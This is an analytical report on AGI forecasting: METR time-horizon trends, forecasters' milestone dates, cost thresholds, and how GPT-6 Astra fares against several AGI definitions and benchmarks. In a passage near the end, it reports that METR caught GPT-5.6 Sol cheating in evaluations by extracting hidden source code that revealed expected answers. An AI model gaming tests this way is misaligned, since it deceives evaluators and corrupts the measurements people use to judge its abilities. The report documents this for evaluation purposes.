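| METR's original trend, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 23 months |
| 2024, estimated in August 2025 | 6.1 months | 20 months |
| 2025, estimated in August 2025 | 4.4 months | 15 months |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 12 months |

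The two estimates from August 2025 come from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). When METR re-measured models on its January 2026 suite, it found a doubling time of about three months since 2024. By that measure, growth sped up once, around 2024, whereas the table seems to show the steady acceleration that Kokotajlo predicted.

*METR Time Horizons* (2026) offers an explanation for a single jump. Developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successes. They could expand it quickly while it used a small share of their compute. Once that share became large, in 2026 or 2027, the post expected the seven-month doubling time to return. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted steady and accelerating curves to four measures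 of ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

There is now also some evidence for Kokotajlo's second reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports what a small team concluded after examining research at Anthropic for 11 weeks. Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, so a new training method may have caused the first jump, and automated research may only now be becoming important.

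The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*) notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

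### From a working week to a working year

If a horizon is h hours now and doubles every d months, it reaches T hours after

*d × log₂(T/h)*

months. METR's earlier suite became unreliable at about 16 hours. From there, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, a work-month of 167 hours takes 3.6 × log₂(10.4) = 12 months, and a work-year of 2,000 hours takes 3.6 × log₂(125) = 25 months. The table repeats the calculation with METR's newest horizon, taken as 40 hours, and then changes one assumption at a time:

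| Assumption | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months to a work-month | Months to a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of the earlier suite | 16 hours | 3.6 months | 12 | 25 |
| METR's newest figures | 40 hours | 3.6 months | 7 | 20 |
| Growth returns to the old rate | 40 hours | 7 months | 14 | 40 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 8 hours | 3.6 months | 16 | 29 |
| OpenAI's own research tasks | 3 hours | 3.6 months | 21 | 34 |

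The 8-hour figure is based on the assumption that the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it was in METR's 2025 study. The 3-hour figure is a guess based on OpenAI's report that its agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours.

Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, METR's newest figures put a work-month horizon around May 2027 and a work-year horizon around the end of May 2028. If growth returned to the old rate, the work-year horizon would come at the end of 2029. An error in the starting horizon matters much less than a change in the growth rate. If METR's estimate were twice the true value, the May 2027 and May 2028 dates would slip by only 3.6 months.

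### Why the work-year is not an AGI date

A model that reached a time horizon of one work-year in 2028 would succeed at half of the year-long tasks in a suite of mostly software work. It would be a 1-year AGI in Ngo's sense only if it produced better work than most experts across most fields.

AI could also do year-long projects before the horizon reaches a year. Like Ngo, Cotra thinks people can split up nearly all very long projects. If all long projects were collections of shorter tasks, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing the others.

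Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because understanding the whole project helps people in ways that their written plans don't capture. Dividing a 6-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than a human team would. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, so that a project wouldn't count as harder merely because it has more separate pieces.

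To use time horizons to predict when AI will reach some other milestone, forecasters have to guess how long a horizon that milestone requires. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI companies could double the speed of their research once models had horizons of about six months. Models would reach such horizons in early 2028 if the pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, though the post's best guess was that progress would slow before then. METR later found roughly that speed-up at Anthropic when the longest measured horizons were about a week, or 25 times shorter. Anthropic's unreleased models may have had longer horizons, but probably not 25 times longer.

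In its April update, the AI Futures Project (2026) lowered Kokotajlo's required 80% horizon for an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's programmers, from 3 years to 1 year. This removes log₂(3) = 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he was then using. The update also moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, so perhaps a third of the change came from a new guess about what the milestone requires. Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 estimates of the required horizon for the superhuman coder differed from each other by a factor of 80, which is 6.3 doublings, or nearly two years at METR's current rate.

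### The AI Futures Project's late-2026 forecasts

In April 2026, Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2030, two years after Kokotajlo's. In November, the whole group moved its forecasts earlier because of METR's findings at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI now speeds up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

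All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

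They dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, matched to a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much AI helps per point of general ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
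| Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The choice of method therefore moves the date of this one milestone by about 16 months. The earliest date moves later if the model must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because that implies slower growth than the model's usual assumption. The latest date comes from extending the trend in employees' reports. It could be too early, because employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, or too late, because the trend leaves out any further acceleration from automated research.

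Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone but puts the chance of reaching it in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also lists six events that people have in mind when they talk about AI timelines, including the arrival of a system with particular abilities, its effects on the physical world, and the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A forecaster could give a different date for each event without being inconsistent.

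Even for one event, "the date" can mean the most likely year or the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in each of the next two years, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* to prevent this confusion. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later.

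### Adding a requirement for copies or compute

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* originally required a Superhuman AI Researcher to be faster than the best human researcher and cheap enough "to run lots of copies". The only test in the November description is whether a company would prefer AI researchers to human ones. Slow or expensive AI might still fail that test, but running lots of copies is no longer a requirement. Lifland's corrected estimate was that cost and speed delayed the superhuman coder by between 9 months and nearly two years.

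The invented company from the comparison of definitions shows how such a delay arises. Its system first does an hour of human work for $1,000, and each definition implies a highest allowable price L. If prices fall by a factor of r each year, the system meets the limit after

*log(1,000/L) / log(r)*

years. The table uses the two rates from the earlier comparison: Newman's tenfold fall every two years, and Epoch AI's 50-fold fall every year.

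| Definition | Highest price per hour | Delay if prices fall tenfold every two years | Delay if prices fall 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-AGI | No limit | None | None |
| Automated Coder (2025) | $200 | 1.4 years | 0.4 years |
| TED-AI | $2.50 | 5.2 years | 1.5 years |
| Superhuman coder | $0.22 | 7.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Amodei's powerful AI | $0.025 | 9.2 years | 2.7 years |

If the company finished this system in January 2028, it would immediately count as a t-AGI, but it wouldn't meet Amodei's definition of powerful AI until 2030 at the faster rate or 2037 at the slower one. These dates are based on a constant company budget. If the budget also tripled every year, the longer delay would shrink from 9.2 years to 4.7.

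The starting price may be much lower than $1,000. On METR's tasks, a successful run typically cost about 3% of what a human would charge, or $3.60 for work a human would do in an hour for $120. At that price, the system would meet the Automated Coder's limit immediately and TED-AI's within four months. It would still take 1.3 to 4.3 years to meet Amodei's.

The same arithmetic applies to the November forecasts, in which someone in the middle of the group's range gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028. In the invented company, Amodei's price limit is a hundredth of TED-AI's, and prices take 14 months to fall that far at the faster rate and four years at the slower one. Adding his requirement would move that forecaster's median from the end of 2027 to early 2029 at the faster rate, or the end of 2031 at the slower one. The forecaster could reasonably choose an earlier date than either,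 because TED-AI could work on making AI cheaper to run.

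## One system judged by several definitions

In September 2026 two technology executives declared that AGI had arrived, and both had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in mind. OpenAI and outside testers had published many results for the model, which makes it a good case for trying out the definitions.

### Two announcements without a test

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said of when people would later say AGI had arrived, "I think it might be about this model" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, 2026). But The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified.

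He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He expected that the previous model, Astra or the one after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He praised Turing for replacing a vague question with an operational definition, but didn't offer one for AGI. The closest he came was describing a system that can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs.

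Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X three days after the launch. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that he mentioned in the post the 100,000 Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train Astra. He also promised 400,000 more. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day.

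Huang had already declared AGI in March, that time based on a specific test. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. According to Fortune (2026), Huang answered "I think it's now" and added that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. The test is precise but narrow, since an AI could pass it with one briefly popular app and still be unable to do most office jobs. Huang called the AGI milestone senseless in August, according to TechSpot, but announced a few weeks later that AI had reached it.

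AGI Society examined both September statements and found no definition, test or standard of evidence in either.

### Critics and supporters

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson said no definition was stable enough to judge Astra by. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with which tools.

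Walsh's prediction probably holds, since even the later GPT-6.2 Astra missed a few of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam. But the human testers missed more, so a definition that disqualifies a system for a few silly mistakes would also disqualify most humans.

The AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel had a different complaint, telling Musser that Astra only did things he could do on his own, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first point doesn't rule out AGI, because most definitions require a system to match humans, not to do things no human can.

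Among the supporters, the research firm Forrester had published its criteria a year in advance. Its report *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* defines AGI as software that pursues goals on its own across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It concluded that Astra had just reached the first of four stages. But that stage only requires a system to be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is hard to reconcile with "general" or "on its own".

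Forrester's evidence also comes from more than one set-up. Forrester credits Astra with learning because of a test in which OpenAI's software preserved the model's reasoning, and with building tools because the model wrote its own code libraries while playing unfamiliar games. The games were run in a different harness, which let the model run code. Astra may well be able to do both at once, but neither result demonstrates it.

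### What testers had measured

AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. The table shows some of those results, with the best score for a Claude model in the launch tables of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

| Test | Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% |
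| OSWorld 2.0 | Using desktop software | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a command line | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert exam questions | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of tests | 61.2 | 65.7 |

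On the general index in the last row, Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1, so anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its overall ability should probably say the same of Claude Fable 5.1. The order depends on the index, though. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Epoch AI's index, with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, because of its mathematics scores.

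Other proposed tests had no direct result. AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain from its design. Some tests need a body, such as the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. OpenAI's launch results include no tests of this kind.

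Marcus answered Huang with a test that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had devised for a bet. It has ten very different tasks, and the two men would treat success at eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The easier tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game and writing legal briefs without invented cases. Three much harder tasks are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

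Forrester objects that three of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Most humans couldn't do any of the three, and a system that did the other seven perfectly would still fail, because the pass mark is eight. The test does, however, have a fixed list of tasks and a pass mark, which neither Brockman nor Huang supplied. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are relevant to one of the tasks, but a verdict would require one system to attempt all ten.

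### One model, two scores

Supporters most often cited a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, tested them on about 500 members of the public. For each level, it compares the number of actions an AI needs with the median among the people who completed that level.

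Each game takes many separate requests to the model, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results, one for each of two harnesses that connect those requests. The standard harness carries forward only whatever notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when a game gets long.

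| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

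The harness mattered more than the effort setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. On games it solved in both, Astra was also 3.66 times as fast in the adapter and used about half as many tokens.

Wu (吴, 2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to really arrive?"), argues that the 62.7% score is closer to the model's ability, while the 99.9% score belongs to a whole, specially optimised system. That seems only half right, because the standard harness is also part of a system. It discards most of the model's thinking after each request, whereas the human testers kept their memories.

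ARC Prize uses the standard harness score to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the adapter score to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games in the standard harness, which Astra did not do.

A definition of AGI can sensibly count a harness as part of the system if the harness contains no help with the particular test. A general-purpose memory can count, because it would be there for any other task. Hints about the games shouldn't count, because they would be the programmers' knowledge. OpenAI says its settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, so by this rule 99.9% is a fair score for Astra with its usual software.

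But then other models deserve the same treatment. OpenAI's launch table compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, had shown that preserving reasoning and condensing the record helped Sol too. Tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, so Astra's lead would still be very large. A result from Strands Agents, which makes harness software, is a more serious problem for supporters. The company reports 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.16% without that harness, so if a nearly perfect score meant AGI, Opus 5 would have qualified too.

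The comparison with people also depends on the choice of human baseline. People can solve every game, but the average tester scored 48%, according to TechRepublic. Astra therefore beat the average tester even in the standard harness.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. But it was far less cost-efficient than the human testers. ARC Prize paid them about $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 attempts. The action count, like Chollet's formula for intelligence, measures how much experience a player needs and leaves out compute.

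ARC Prize said in advance that a full score wouldn't prove AGI, and it says of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks.

### Adding up a company's models

Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. AGI Society counts the proof as evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not that Astra could have found it.

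That is the right way to treat a claim about one model. Astra has mathematical results of its own. For example, it helped show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous limit of 240. The Navier–Stokes proof better supports Brockman's vaguer claim that an AGI *era* has begun, since an era can include models that OpenAI hasn't released.

A company could also submit several models combined as one system. Suppose models A and B each beat most experts on 40% of cognitive tasks, including 20% on which both do. Neither model passes a test that requires "most tasks", but together they cover 60%. The system still has to choose a model for each task, and on 40% of all tasks only one of the two succeeds. If it chooses the wrong model for a quarter of those, it succeeds on only 50% of all tasks and fails the test. A tester should therefore run the whole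 system, including the part that chooses, under one budget, instead of adding up the best scores that each model got separately.

Using evidence from older models is easier to justify. If an earlier GPT model could pass for a human in conversation, Astra probably can too, although a new model is sometimes worse than the old one at a particular task. A stronger model's success doesn't show that a weaker one can do the same.

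### The verdicts

The next table applies the main definitions to Astra as it was in September and then to the best public evidence on models up to early December.

| Definition | GPT-6 Astra | Newest models | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task length:** t-AGI | Pass for short t, unknown for long t | The same | Contests with experts across most fields |
| **Breadth:** DeepMind's Emerging AGI | Pass | Pass | None |
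| **Breadth:** DeepMind's Competent AGI | Unknown | Unknown | An agreed list of tasks, and skilled adults' scores on them |
| **Breadth:** psychometric score of 100% | Almost certainly fail | Almost certainly fail | A full profile, especially memory over days |
| **Breadth:** Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not shown | Not shown | One system's attempt at all ten |
| **Economic value:** OpenAI's charter | Not shown | Probably fail | Results for most kinds of paid work |
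| **Economic value:** every task, better and more cheaply | Fail | Fail | None |
| **Resources:** Automated Coder | Probably fail | Probably fail | A company's progress without human coders |
| **Resources:** Amodei's powerful AI | Probably fail | Probably fail | Number and speed of copies, and comparisons with top scientists |

On task length, METR's horizon of about a working week applies mainly to software and depends on letting the model write and act at length. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra's 50% horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes when it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. A working week is 60 to 160 times as long, though the two figures come from different tasks.

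Cheating can also distort a horizon. In a test before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than it had caught any public model evaluated in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs, so a definition based on success has to specify whether exploiting a fault in the test counts as success.

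Astra's rating for breadth depends largely on memory. OpenAI lets Astra keep notes during long coding sessions and search earlier parts of the session. Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote the psychometric definition, would probably regard this as a workaround for a missing ability. Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a model stores memories in its parameters or on a scratchpad, as long as the system learns. If notes count, Astra might score points for memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero. Forrester supports the AGI label but observes that what Astra learned in the games disappeared at the end of each run.

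OpenAI could have produced better evidence on economic value. TechRepublic noted that the launch materials omitted GDPval, the company's own test of professional work, even though OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on such work. The closest substitute in the results table is Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench, which doesn't suggest that Astra outperforms people at most office work.

OpenAI has disclosed too little for a firm verdict on resources, but its price list allows a rough estimate. Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, and GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. If Astra needs as many, it would do an hour of human work for $5 to $50. Under the hypothetical company's price limits, given earlier, that would be cheap enough for an Automated Coder but not for TED-AI, which had to cost $2.50 or less.

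Amodei's definition requires the training chips to run millions of copies at 10 or more times human speed. OpenAI trained Astra on a little over 100,000 chips, so two million copies would mean about 20 on each chip. If human speed is 10 tokens per second, each chip would have to generate 2,000 tokens per second. Some models can do that on current hardware, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra can, because Brockman declined to discuss its architecture.

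Later models scored higher, but few verdicts changed. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The verdict under the charter's definition moves from "not shown" to "probably fail" because GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two leaders on Epoch AI's index, fell short of the employee standard in Hong's test. That test covered only one research institute, which is a small sample of the economy.
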